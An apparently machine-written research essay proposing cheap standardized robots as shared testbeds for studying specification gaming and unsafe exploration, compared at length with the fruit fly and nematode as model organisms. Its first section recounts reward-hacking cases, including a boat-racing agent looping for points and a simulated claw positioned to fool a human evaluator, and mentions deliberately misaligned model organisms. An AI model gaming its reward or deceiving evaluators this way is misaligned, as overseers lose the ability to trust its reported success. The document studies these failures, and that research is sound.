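# Standardized cheap robots as shared testbeds for specification gaming in physical agents

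## Specification gaming, unsafe exploration and model organisms

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a stated objective without achieving what its designer intended. Researchers have recorded it for decades in programs that learn by trial and error. Another problem with these programs is unsafe exploration, the harm an agent does to itself or its surroundings while it tries actions in order to learn. Most recorded cases come from video games, simulators and other software. The few from physical robots are hard to compare because they involve different machines in different laboratories.

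Geneticists made much of their progress by studying a few species, including the fruit fly and the nematode worm. Many laboratories bred these animals from shared stocks, so one group could repeat and extend another's work. A cheap robot of a single design, used in many laboratories, might play the same role in research on specification gaming and unsafe exploration. Whether it could depends first on what those laboratories would have to measure.

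Most of the cases involve reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores how things went. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from across machine learning, gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. It begins with more or less random actions instead of programmed arm movements, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions, so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. The algorithm works to increase the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. A run is one complete training of one policy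 from its starting point, and two runs of the same algorithm can end in quite different behaviour.

### Proxy rewards and true objectives

In a game, the reward is computed in code, whereas a robot's reward comes from sensors, software and sometimes a human observer. Together these form the reward channel, which turns physical events into a reward number. The training algorithm optimizes this number, called the proxy reward. The true objective is what the designer wants, and it needs a separate measurement.

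Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Circling the lagoon is an exploit, a particular behaviour that raises the proxy reward (the score) without advancing the true objective (finishing the race). Many authors use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. It is more useful to reserve "reward hacking" for cases where the flawed specification is the reward an agent trains on, since people can also game a contest rule or a test score that no algorithm ever optimized.

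Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Write P(π) for the average proxy return of a policy π and T(π) for its average true return. The proxy is hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, such that

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

This means that some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the reward includes only the attic.

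| Rooms the robot cleans | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the first row to the second raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable. If the reward instead counts the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, no switch raises the proxy while lowering the true return, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. Small differences in the owner's values matter too. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward that treats them all alike is not hackable by this definition. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5.

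The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including those that choose their actions partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward. If the weights of two rewards point in different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise the return under one and lower it under the other.

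Almost any reward that a laboratory could write for a robot is therefore hackable, so showing that one is hackable would not be a discovery. The definition does not settle whether training ever reaches the bad policy. That has to be tested, and the result could well differ between a simulator and a machine with worn gears. Pan and colleagues (2022), whose experiments Skalse and colleagues summarize, built flawed proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments, the true and proxy returns rise together for a while, then the true return collapses as the proxy return keeps rising.

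An experiment needs only a much smaller version of the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to just two policies, the best one for a learned reward and a reference policy. A laboratory can establish that an exploit is real with two policies and the same four numbers as in the table.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents test environments that each have a visible reward and a performance function that the agent never observes. The environments are grids of at most ten cells by ten. In one of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for each step, and a box stands in the way. The short route takes five steps and pushes the box into a corner, from which it cannot be retrieved. The detour takes seven steps and leaves the box movable. The visible reward is 45 for the short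 route and 43 for the detour, but the hidden function subtracts 10 for the cornered box, so the short route scores 35 and the detour still scores 43, as *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) explains. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) later uses the same combination of visible reward and hidden performance function to document reward hacking by the language model GPT-5-Mini.

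Implementing the performance function takes one more line of code in a gridworld, but on a robot it requires a second set of instruments, or a person with a tape measure, whose readings are never used in training.

### Harm during training and harm afterwards

The cornered box is damage that the reward ignored. A common way to bring damage into the mathematics is to give it a number of its own. In a constrained Markov decision process, which *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, takes as its framework, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward after each action. With R(π) for the expected sum of rewards and C(π) for the expected sum of costs, the problem is to

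maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer sets. Say a collision costs 1, and d is 0.1 per episode. Leaving aside any discount for later costs, a policy that collides once in ten episodes just meets the limit. So does a policy that runs cleanly 99 times and in the hundredth episode does ten units of damage. The constraint concerns an average, and the owner of a single robot may care a good deal about which of the two it is.

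The constraint also applies to one policy at a time, and training passes through many. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) distinguishes between requiring the final policy to respect the limit and requiring the policy at every learning iteration to respect it. An algorithm can meet the first requirement while repeatedly violating the second during training. To meet both, the agent must know something about what is dangerous before trying it, so that it can stay among policies it already judges safe with high probability, improve within that set, and enlarge the set carefully.

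Unsafe exploration, which concerns the second demand, is harm done during learning. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) lists a common measure of it, the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. A finished policy that knocks things over is a different failure, with different remedies. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) uses one of them, a filter that corrects dangerous commands as the policy runs. Such a filter can protect a robot at work without making its earlier training safer.

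*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that standard algorithms guarantee neither kind of safety. It also illustrates how roboticists often avoid the problem. Its policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone were trained in simulation and then run on the real machines without further training, a practice known as sim-to-real transfer. This is sensible engineering, but any falls during training happen in simulation, so the physical robots produce no data on unsafe exploration.

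### How much of the evidence comes from hardware

*AI Finds A Way* illustrates how thin the physical record is. Dharna and colleagues assembled 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, from the work of more than 100 researchers. Only two happened on physical hardware, and neither involved a robot. In one, a circuit evolved into a radio receiver when its designers wanted an oscillator.

The other took place in a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. A controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma stable, which the physicists had doubted it could do, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the device. The physicists feared that something would break and asked the team not to use the strategy again, so the team retrained the controller without those coils. In the terms above, the strain was a harm that nobody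 had written down. Because it came from a controller that was already trained, the case is weak evidence about the dangers of exploration.

The claw anecdote very likely describes a simulated robot, though it is the one most easily mistaken for a third hardware case. An agent was meant to learn to grasp an object, and a person judged its success from video clips. It learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The phrase "physical manipulation tasks" in Dharna and colleagues' abstract could easily lead a reader to picture a real robot arm. The original account, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes tests in "simulated robotics and Atari domains". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the research paper behind that post, places its robotics tasks in MuJoCo,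 a physics simulator. Neither source specifically calls the claw "simulated", so this is an inference, though a straightforward one.

The claw is still a real instance of reward hacking, and it is instructive for robotics because the weakness was in the reward channel, where a person with no sense of depth judged the scene from a single camera angle. In the simulator, the team could draw thick white lines into the scene to help evaluators judge distance. With a physical arm, they would have needed another camera or marks on the table, and either might have introduced its own blind spot. The evidence is also slight, since OpenAI described the behaviour only in a short animation and two sentences and did not report how many runs ended that way.

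Dharna and colleagues gathered their 26 cases from published accounts, their own networks and a public call, and they looked for surprising ones. The figure of two in 26 therefore mostly reflects where people work, and it is not an estimate of how often physical agents misbehave. The collection also misses some cases, such as a robot that learned to take shortcuts through a marble maze.

Time and money explain much of the imbalance. Games are cheap to simulate and often run faster than real time. When the OpenAI team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a person spent less than an hour giving feedback while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience. A physical robot would have needed 70 real hours to gain the same experience, and its bad landings would have broken parts that cost money to replace.

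### Model organisms in biology and in AI safety

If each physical case is expensive and each laboratory has its own machine, a shared machine is an obvious thing to try. The equivalent in biology is the model organism. *What's So Special about Model Organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) defines this as a species that researchers study intensively in the hope that the findings will hold for other species. The paper distinguishes the organism on the bench, its representational scope (the range of species to which researchers mean to extend the results), and its representational target (the phenomenon under study). Two geneticists can run the same breeding experiment on the same flies, with one making a claim about insects and the other about all animals. Their claims differ only in scope, and the wider claim needs more support from sources other than the flies.

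In AI safety, "model organism" has come to mean an AI model deliberately given a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive, so that researchers can study how the trait arises and what removes it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed building such models in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues did so in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training small language models on narrow sets of bad advice, for example on medicine, until the models also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Such a model is more like a mouse strain bred to develop tumours than like laboratory mice in general.

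A standard robot would be a model organism in the biologists' sense. Laboratories would adopt it because it was cheap, available and the same everywhere, not because it was built to misbehave. They could still borrow the safety researchers' practice of planting a known flaw, by putting one in the reward and watching whether agents exploit it. The flaw would then be in the specification, and the agent would start out ordinary.

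Ankeny and Leonelli's distinction applies to the robot. A laboratory might study a small plastic arm with hobby motors and intend its findings to cover other copies of that arm, cheap arms in general, or every machine that learns from a camera and a reward. Identical hardware in fifty laboratories would make it easy to check whether the findings hold for other copies of the arm, but would provide very little evidence that they hold for every machine that learns this way.

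## How the fruit fly became a standard laboratory animal

*Drosophila melanogaster* is a small fly that gathers on ripe fruit. It can go from egg to adult in as little as ten days, and a pair may have up to a thousand offspring. In *Lords of the Fly* (1994), the historian Robert Kohler argued that the standard fly is a laboratory tool that the zoologist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his group at Columbia University had to build. Biology students usually learn instead that Morgan picked the fly for its fast growth and many offspring when he set out to study heredity. *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics* (Kohler, 1999) condenses the book's argument into an essay.

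### Why the fly suited Morgan's laboratory

Laboratories first kept fruit flies mainly for students. The flies were plentiful in orchards in autumn and stayed active through the winter, and a student who killed a culture could replace it for almost nothing. Morgan wanted an animal that was cheaper than mice and would fit into a very small laboratory, according to the review *Drosophila melanogaster: How and Why It Became a Model Organism*.

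For about two years Morgan subjected flies to intense selection, hoping they would enter a "mutating period" and begin to vary beyond their usual range. He was not looking for a better way to study heredity. The flies never entered such a period, but in the first months of 1910 a few clearly distinct mutants appeared, the most striking of which had white eyes instead of red. The white eyes turned up in males and followed the ratios that Gregor Mendel had found in peas. Morgan had doubted that hereditary factors sit on chromosomes, the threadlike structures in the cell nucleus, and this result changed his mind. He soon stopped working with his other experimental animals.

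Kohler attributes the timing to the size of the experiments. Visible mutations occur in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand. At a rate of three per hundred thousand, a student project with 300 flies has less than a one percent chance of producing a mutant, while some of Morgan's experiments required him to inspect more than a hundred thousand flies. William Castle's fly experiments at Harvard were probably large enough too, but Castle only wanted to know how well inbred flies reproduced, so he counted pupae to save time and never looked closely at many adults. Rare exploits in robots are similarly hard to find, because a laboratory needs many runs to encounter one and has to be measuring something that would reveal it. This is a good reason to pool runs from many laboratories.

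### From mutants to a map

Female fruit flies have two X chromosomes, and males have an X and a Y. When a female makes an egg, her two X chromosomes can exchange matching pieces, which geneticists call crossing-over. A son gets his only X from his mother, so his appearance shows which combination of X-linked genes was in the egg.

New mutations on the X chromosome appeared quickly. *Sex-linked Inheritance in Drosophila* (Morgan and Bridges, 1916) dates white eyes to May 1910, stunted "rudimentary" wings to June, miniature wings to August, vermilion eyes to November and a yellow body to January 1911. Some pairs of these traits were nearly always inherited together, while others often separated. Morgan suggested that genes separate more often the farther apart they lie on the chromosome.

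Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate with a desk in the laboratory, realized that counts of flies could therefore be used to measure distances along the chromosome. In *Alfred Henry Sturtevant*, Lewis (1976) quotes him recalling that he went home after a conversation with Morgan and spent most of the night on the first chromosome map instead of his homework. He published the work in 1913. Arizona State University's *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* explains that the map placed six factors at five positions because two of them never separated.

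One unit on such a map is one percent of crossing-over. Suppose a female carries yellow body and white eyes on one X chromosome and the normal versions of both genes on the other. Of 1,000 sons, about 990 will have both mutations or neither, and about 10 will have only one of them. Those 10 came from eggs in which a crossover fell between the two genes, so the genes lie

10 / 1,000 = 1 percent, or 1 unit, apart.

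In a similar cross, white is 5 units from bifid, a mutation of the wings. Yellow and bifid should be 1 + 5 = 6 units apart if white lies between them, or 5 − 1 = 4 units apart if yellow lies in the middle. Morgan and Bridges report about 6, so the order is yellow, white, bifid. The third count also tests the theory that genes lie in a line, because if they do, it has to agree with the other two.

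For genes that are far apart, adding up the short distances between them gives a larger figure than counting recombinant offspring directly. Two crossovers can occur between the same pair of genes, and the second restores the original combination of the outer genes, so the direct count misses both. Eosin, an eye colour, and bar, an eye shape, are 56 units apart by addition, but a direct count gives slightly under 50 percent. Sturtevant dealt with this by breeding flies that carried three mutations. If only the middle gene has been exchanged, two crossovers must have occurred.

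### Why mapping needed a rebuilt fly

These map distances often rest on differences of a few percent, so undercounting one kind of fly shifts a gene's position on the map. In crowded bottles, larvae competed for food, and weak mutants died more often than strong ones. Morgan and Bridges threw out the early data on rudimentary wings for this reason, and the group began to put a single mother in each large bottle.

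Bridges worked out a way to cancel the error caused by the remaining deaths. Suppose the true distance between two genes is 20 units, and half of all flies with both mutations die before anyone counts them. The experimenter runs the cross in two versions. In one, the mother carries both mutations on the same chromosome, so the double mutants are non-crossovers and their deaths make crossovers look too common. In the other, she carries one mutation on each chromosome of the pair, so the double mutants are crossovers and their deaths make crossovers look too rare. With 1,000 eggs in each version, the numbers are as follows:

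| Cross | Survivors without a crossover | Survivors with a crossover | Apparent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mutations on one chromosome | 600 | 200 | 25.0 |
| One mutation on each chromosome | 800 | 150 | 15.8 |
| Both versions pooled | 1,400 | 350 | 20.0 |

Some problems came from the flies' own genes, so better bottles and arithmetic could not fix them. Kohler describes wild flies as carrying many modifier genes, which change the effects of other genes, and hidden lethal genes. A mother with a lethal gene on one of her X chromosomes loses half her sons, along with most of the gene combinations those sons would have shown. Flies of the same species from different places gave different results in the same cross.

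In *Genetic Factors Affecting the Strength of Linkage in Drosophila*, Sturtevant (1917) described a cross he made in 1913 between a wild female from a Nova Scotia stock and a male that carried two mutations, vestigial and speck. These mutations usually show about 37 percent crossing-over. He tested one daughter of the pair and found no crossovers among her 99 offspring, where he would have expected about 37.

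Mapping was controversial for its first decade, and critics could take every discrepancy of this kind as a sign that the method worked only at Columbia. The group first tried correction factors, which did not help enough. Standard food, bottles and procedures helped more. In the end, Bridges spent about ten years building new mapping strains of fly, combining pieces of chromosomes from many stocks, and these strains gave clean, repeatable counts.

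Kohler points out that the aims of Mendelian genetics were now built into the standard fly. If geneticists breed flies until the flies give the expected ratios, the ratios are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear to be. The best answer to this objection is that the theory also explained flies that the standard stocks left out. Sturtevant went on breeding the Nova Scotia strain in very large numbers, and by about 1915 he and Hermann Muller, another of Morgan's students, had isolated the factors that suppressed crossing-over. Sturtevant later showed that these were inversions, stretches of chromosome in which the genes run in reverse order. In the 1930s geneticists saw the inversions under the microscope in the giant chromosomes of fly larvae's salivary glands, in the arrangement that he had deduced from crosses.

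Standardization can also make a phenomenon easier to see, which most discussions overlook, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Developmental Biology*. A chromosome without inversions shows crossing-over more plainly than a typical wild one does. But if Sturtevant had discarded the Nova Scotia flies as a bad batch, he would have lost a discovery. Robot laboratories would face the same choice over a loose joint or a flickering lamp. Fixing it would make results agree, but might also remove a flaw that an agent would have exploited.

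### How flies travelled between laboratories

The new stocks could not settle the doubts about Columbia until other laboratories had them. From the earliest years, Morgan's group gave live flies free to any qualified researcher who asked, including strains on which it had published nothing. Kohler reconstructs the unwritten rules from the letters sent with the flies. Recipients had to return the favour if asked, tell the donor which experiments they planned, and ask permission before using certain elaborate stocks that had taken special skill to make. The flies were treated as common property, though a researcher could claim a problem for a while. When the Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier used one of Bridges's special stocks without asking, the others wondered whether they could trust him with more.

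Exchanging strains did more for reproducibility than publication alone could have. A sceptic in another city could repeat a cross with the same strain and see the result first-hand. The letters also brought other laboratories practical advice, early results and plans well before any journal article did.

Morgan attributed this generosity to the fly. "Drosophila is like the air we breathe", he wrote, "there is enough for all." Kohler calls the fly a breeder reactor because each mapping experiment produced new mutants that also needed mapping. In 1911 and 1912 Morgan was so far behind that he sent stocks to biology teachers at small colleges, who did part of the work in return for a doctorate. Sharing was also easier because, unusually, no group of comparable size and talent challenged Morgan's for almost 25 years. Kohler finds that teams race and keep secrets when only one can win, as in the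 search for a new vitamin or a disease gene. Robots do not breed, so a laboratory that gives one away has one fewer. It can still share designs, code, training logs and newly discovered exploits as freely as Bridges shared flies, provided there are more open questions than any one group could answer.

In 1934 Bridges and the geneticist Milislav Demerec started *Drosophila Information Service*, an informal newsletter that printed lists of laboratories' stocks, descriptions of new mutants and notes on technique. Geneticists could look up who kept a particular strain and how others raised their flies, details that journal articles often omitted.

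A fly strain lasts only as long as someone keeps moving it to fresh food, so it can disappear when its owner retires. Stock centres solved this problem. The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center at Indiana University maintains strains and supplies them to other laboratories. In *Fruit fly central* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), a geneticist who used the center's flies constantly during a career of more than four decades says that much of that work would have been impossible without them. Stock centres also let a laboratory order the strain named in an old paper and repeat the experiment. However, the flies keep breeding in the meantime, so their genes can change while the strain's name stays the same.

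### How typical the fly is

Success attracted funding as well as researchers. Ankeny and Leonelli describe grant systems that push researchers either to work on a recognized model organism or to argue that their own species is one. If biology concentrates on a few species, it matters a lot whether those species are typical.

Jessica Bolker (1995), in *Model systems in developmental biology*, argued that laboratory species differ from most animals in predictable ways. Developmental biologists choose species for practical reasons, and the traits that make a species practical are linked to other features of its biology. Laboratory species tend to develop rapidly, and their development is highly canalized, meaning that it reaches the same result despite differences in genes or surroundings. Choosing species for convenience can therefore mislead biologists in a consistent way, rather than just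 leaving them uncertain as a small random sample would. For example, it can make development look less sensitive to temperature or food than it is in most animals.

Morgan's own laboratory applied such a filter to mutations instead of species. A mutation called abnormal abdomen blurs a fly's black bands, but only if the fly grows up in a moist bottle with plenty of fresh food. As the bottle dries out, flies with the same gene emerge looking normal. Morgan studied the effect at length, but he and Bridges considered the mutation of little value for mapping. Their counts support that view. They found 1.2 percent crossing-over between yellow and white and 1.7 percent between white and abnormal, which should put yellow and abnormal 2.9 units apart, but the direct count gave 2.0. With more than 15,000 flies behind each figure, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It was sensible to prefer mutations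 that looked the same in every bottle for mapping, but anyone who judged from them how strongly genes determine an animal's traits would have overestimated the effect of genes.

The gene *bicoid* is a good test of how far one famous fly result extends. A mother fly deposits RNA copies of the gene at the front end of her egg. The embryo makes Bicoid protein from them, and the protein's concentration falls towards the tail. Bicoid controls dozens of other genes and blocks production of Caudal, a protein that helps form the tail end. An embryo without Bicoid grows a second tail end in place of its head and thorax.

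Most other insects, including beetles, wasps and mosquitoes, build their heads without *bicoid*, so biologists can't assume that what they learn about the gene in fruit flies applies to all insects. *Ancient mechanisms for the evolution of the bicoid homeodomain's function* explains that the gene belongs to the Cyclorrhapha, a large group of flies that appeared more than 140 million years ago. It arose when an ancestor of that group acquired a second copy of an older gene, *Hox3*, and one copy took on a new role, according to *Escaping Constraints to Innovate*. *Embryo polarity in moth flies and mosquitoes relies on distinct old genes* identifies other genes that set the head end in those two groups of flies.

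*Bicoid* supports only part of Bolker's argument. It shows that relying on a single species can mislead, but not that choosing the species for convenience was to blame. A whole branch of flies shares the gene, including many species that no laboratory would want to keep, so picking a species from that branch at random would have led to the same mistake.

Defenders of model organisms can also point to the genes that act after *bicoid*. In beetles, wasps and midges, a network of genes much like the fruit fly's lays out the body from head to tail, although different genes activate it at the front. The Hox genes, which help to determine what each part of the body becomes, have kept their arrangement and function across nearly all animals with a left and a right side. *Unexpected mutual regulation underlies paralogue functional diversification* describes insect *Hox3* as a striking exception.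 Sturtevant's mapping method also worked in many other organisms, including humans. In *The choice of model organisms in evo-devo*, Jenner and Wills say the standard species were crucial in founding the study of how development evolves, but recommend choosing new ones carefully. Bolker (2014), in *Model species in evo-devo*, came to describe standard and newer species as complementary.

Much of what biologists learned from flies did generalize, as the defenders say, because flies and people inherited many of the same genes from a shared ancestor. But biologists had to study other animals to learn that the Hox genes were widespread and *bicoid* was not. Robots have no common ancestor in this sense. If a finding about one cheap arm carries over to a different machine, it will have to be because of something they share, such as the learning algorithm or the kind of sensor that supplies the reward.

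### Canton-S flies from different laboratories

Two laboratories that use the same strain may not have the same animal, which is a more basic concern than whether the fly is typical of other species. Canton-S is one of the most widely used wild-type strains, the non-mutant flies with which geneticists compare their mutants. Bridges established it, and geneticists valued its low mutation rate. Seymour Benzer introduced it to research on genes and behaviour in 1967 because the flies respond strongly to light. Many laboratories have since kept their own stocks under the same name.

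Colomb, Brembs and colleagues (2015) compared five of these stocks in *Sub-strains of Drosophila Canton-S differ markedly in their locomotor behavior*. One had come to Berlin by way of Würzburg and Missouri, one from San Francisco, and one from San Diego through Brisbane. The other two came from one laboratory in Paris, where one had split off from the other in 2007. The Berlin laboratory kept all five under the same conditions for years before testing them.

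In the test, a fly with shortened wings walks for five minutes on a round platform 117 millimetres across. Water surrounds the platform, and two black stripes stand out of reach on opposite sides. Wild-type flies typically walk back and forth between the stripes. The experimenters tested 11 or 12 females from each stock in 2012, repeated the experiment in 2013 with new equipment, and calculated twelve measures of how each fly moved.

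The stocks all had the same name but fell into three groups, which differed most in how directly the flies headed for the stripes. The average deviation was about 10 degrees in the most strongly attracted stock and about 30 in the least attracted, compared with 44 for a random walk. The two Paris stocks were in different groups.

The samples are small, and Colomb and colleagues ran no separate significance test on the stripe angles. But the overall differences between stocks were much larger than those between the two years, even though the equipment had changed. The stocks also did not become more alike from one year to the next, which counts against the idea that flies were adapting to their laboratories. Colomb and colleagues think founder effects are more likely. When someone starts a new stock with a few flies, the whole stock inherits whatever genes those few happen to carry.

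Such differences can create a false disagreement between laboratories. Two groups tested flies with a mutation in a gene called *crammer*, and only one reported a defect in short-term memory. The mutants scored the same in both studies, but the Canton-S controls scored differently, which led to the different conclusions. Mouse and worm strains have diverged in a similar way. Robots of the same model could easily diverge too, as laboratories replace their motors, recalibrate their cameras and update their software.

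As a remedy, Colomb and colleagues suggest that one supplier keep a very large, freely interbreeding population, from which every laboratory would regularly buy fresh flies. That would make controls comparable but results less general, because the same mutation can have different effects in flies with different genes elsewhere. A whole field would draw conclusions from one population, and a population's peculiarities can be considerable. For example, Brembs (2023), in *Kicked out Canton S*, dropped a Canton-S stock from a flight experiment because the flies "didn't fly properly", and used a wild-type strain from Berlin instead.

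## How the nematode worm's reference strain helped and misled

Canton-S flies kept in different laboratories diverged but kept the same name. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is easier to keep uniform, because it fertilizes itself, producing nearly identical offspring, and laboratories can store it frozen for decades. Few animals are as standardized. Even so, its reference strain has misled biologists about how the species feeds, senses oxygen and ages.

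### Why Brenner chose the worm

Morgan's fly began as a cheap animal for students, whereas Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, set out to find a model organism. In June 1963 he wrote to the head of his laboratory, Max Perutz, that biologists had solved nearly all the classical problems of molecular biology or would solve them within a decade. He wanted to turn to development and the nervous system, as Ankeny (2001) recounts. In a proposal to the Medical Research Council that October, quoted in *Developmental genetics with model organisms*, he asked for an animal with a short life cycle and relatively few cells, suitable for genetics and small enough to handle in large numbers, "like a micro-organism". He first considered a related worm, *C. briggsae*, but had settled on *C. elegans* by 1965, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in genetics.

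The worm is transparent and about a millimetre long. It completes its life cycle in three days, and a single animal produces 300 to 350 offspring, so thousands can live in one petri dish. Laboratory worms eat the bacterium *E. coli*. *C. elegans outside the Petri dish* points out that biologists chose this food because many laboratories already had it, not because wild worms live on it. Brenner's founding 1974 paper described about 300 mutants and assigned them to about a hundred genes.

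Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which make both sperm and eggs. Suppose one carries two versions of a gene, A and a. When it fertilizes itself, a quarter of its offspring are AA, a quarter are aa, and half are still mixed. The mixed share halves again in every generation, so after n generations it is

(1/2)ⁿ.

The worm usually reproduces by fertilizing itself. Of the genes for which the first worm carried two different versions, the average share for which a descendant still carries both halves with each generation of self-fertilization. It is under 1 percent after seven generations and about 0.1 percent after ten. A geneticist who starts with one worm and moves a single descendant to a fresh dish each generation soon has a stock of nearly identical worms. Males are rare, but they allow geneticists to cross strains.

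A fly strain changes for as long as someone keeps breeding it. Laboratories can limit this change in worms by freezing them, because frozen worms do not breed. A laboratory can thaw a sample, use its descendants for a few months, then discard them and thaw another.

### What a shared worm made possible

Brenner called his wild-type strain N2, and hundreds of laboratories now use it. The *Caenorhabditis* Genetics Center, a stock centre that opened in the late 1970s, distributes N2 along with thousands of mutants. From 1975 an informal newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, carried methods and early results between laboratories, much as *Drosophila Information Service* did for fly geneticists.

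Two projects depended heavily on the worm's uniformity. John Sulston and colleagues watched cells divide under the microscope and by 1983 had traced the ancestry of all 959 non-reproductive cells in the adult hermaphrodite. A single chart of these divisions is useful only because they follow almost the same course in every worm. Another 131 cells form and then die, and they are nearly always the same ones, so geneticists could look for genes that control cell death. Brenner, Sulston and Robert Horvitz shared the 2002 Nobel prize for work on cell development and death in the worm. Brenner called the worm the fourth winner in his Nobel lecture, according to *Keeping neurons in shape with fats*.

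The other project was the first map of an animal's entire nervous system. John White and others traced nerve fibres through more than 8,000 very thin slices, according to *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration*. *The beginning of connectomics* recounts that their manuscript reached the Royal Society in August 1984. The team pieced the map together from several worms, which would have made little sense if each worm had been wired differently.

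The worm's regularity also fits Bolker's warning that convenient species tend to develop in unusually fixed ways. In vertebrates, a cell's fate depends much less strictly on its ancestry. Biologists could still use the worm's cell chart without assuming that other animals share it, because they could search other species for relatives of the genes it had helped them find.

### How N2 changed in the laboratory

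N2 was already a laboratory animal when Brenner received it. Its ancestor came from Bristol in about 1951, and Ellsworth Dougherty took the descendants to California. From 1956 his laboratory there kept one stock in sterile liquid and another on agar, a firm jelly, with *E. coli* as food. In 1964 he sent Brenner the worms that became N2, and Brenner's laboratory kept them on agar until it froze the strain in about 1970. The liquid stock survives as LSJ1.

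N2 worms spread out over a patch of bacteria and feed alone, whereas most wild strains gather in groups, often at the patch's edge. In 1998 Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann traced the difference to one amino acid in NPR-1, a receptor on nerve cells. At position 215, N2 has valine and the group-feeding strains have phenylalanine. This looked like natural variation, especially because twelve other strains, supposedly from the wild, also fed alone and carried the N2 version.

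LSJ1 did not fit this account, because it should have been N2's sibling but fed in groups and had phenylalanine. Either LSJ1 did not come from Bristol, or the N2 version had arisen in the laboratory and the twelve "wild" strains were N2 under other names. Weber, De and colleagues settled the question by sequencing LSJ1 in *Whole Genome Sequencing Highlights Genetic Changes Associated with Laboratory Domestication* (2010).

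They found 3,246 apparent differences from the published N2 genome. Of these, 2,038 were probably errors in the published sequence, because other N2 stocks matched LSJ1 at those points. That left 1,208 real differences, including 877 changes of a single DNA letter. Earlier experiments had put the worm's mutation rate at 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per letter per generation, and its genome has about 10⁸ letters. Both lines had been collecting mutations since they separated, so the number of generations since then is roughly

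877 / (2 × 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁸) ≈ 1,620.

At four days per generation, this is about 18 years, which fits the known history of the two stocks. LSJ1 and N2 came from the same laboratory stock, so solitary feeding had evolved in the laboratory. The twelve solitary strains were almost certainly N2 worms that had contaminated other cultures or been mislabeled. Anyone who had checked N2 against that collection would have been falsely reassured that its solitary feeding was natural.

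The gene *glb-5* has a similar history. *Quantitative mapping of a digenic behavioral trait implicates globin variation* (2009) compares N2 with a strain from Hawaii. When oxygen and carbon dioxide changed together, the two strains responded in opposite ways, and the researchers traced the difference to *npr-1* and *glb-5*. *Natural variation in a neural globin tunes oxygen sensing* (2009) explains that the protein GLB-5 adjusts oxygen-sensing nerve cells to respond to small changes near 21 percent, the level in air. Wild worms use this sense to find food. They move away from 21 percent oxygen and settle where it falls to 19 percent, which is usually where the bacteria are thickest, according to Gross (2014). N2 lost these behaviours through two mutations, one that makes NPR-1 overactive and one that disables *glb-5*.

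Weber and colleagues compared N2 with LSJ1. After an hour on a patch of bacteria, nearly 90 percent of LSJ1 worms were at its border, compared with 32 percent of N2 worms. More than a quarter of LSJ1 worms were in groups, but fewer than 5 percent of N2 worms were. While feeding, LSJ1 worms slowed down as oxygen fell from 21 to 19 and then to 17 percent, whereas N2 worms crawled slowly at all three levels. A biologist who studied only N2 would have concluded that *C. elegans* feeds alone and hardly responds to such changes in oxygen. Any laboratory with N2 could have confirmed both conclusions, even though they are wrong for most wild worms.

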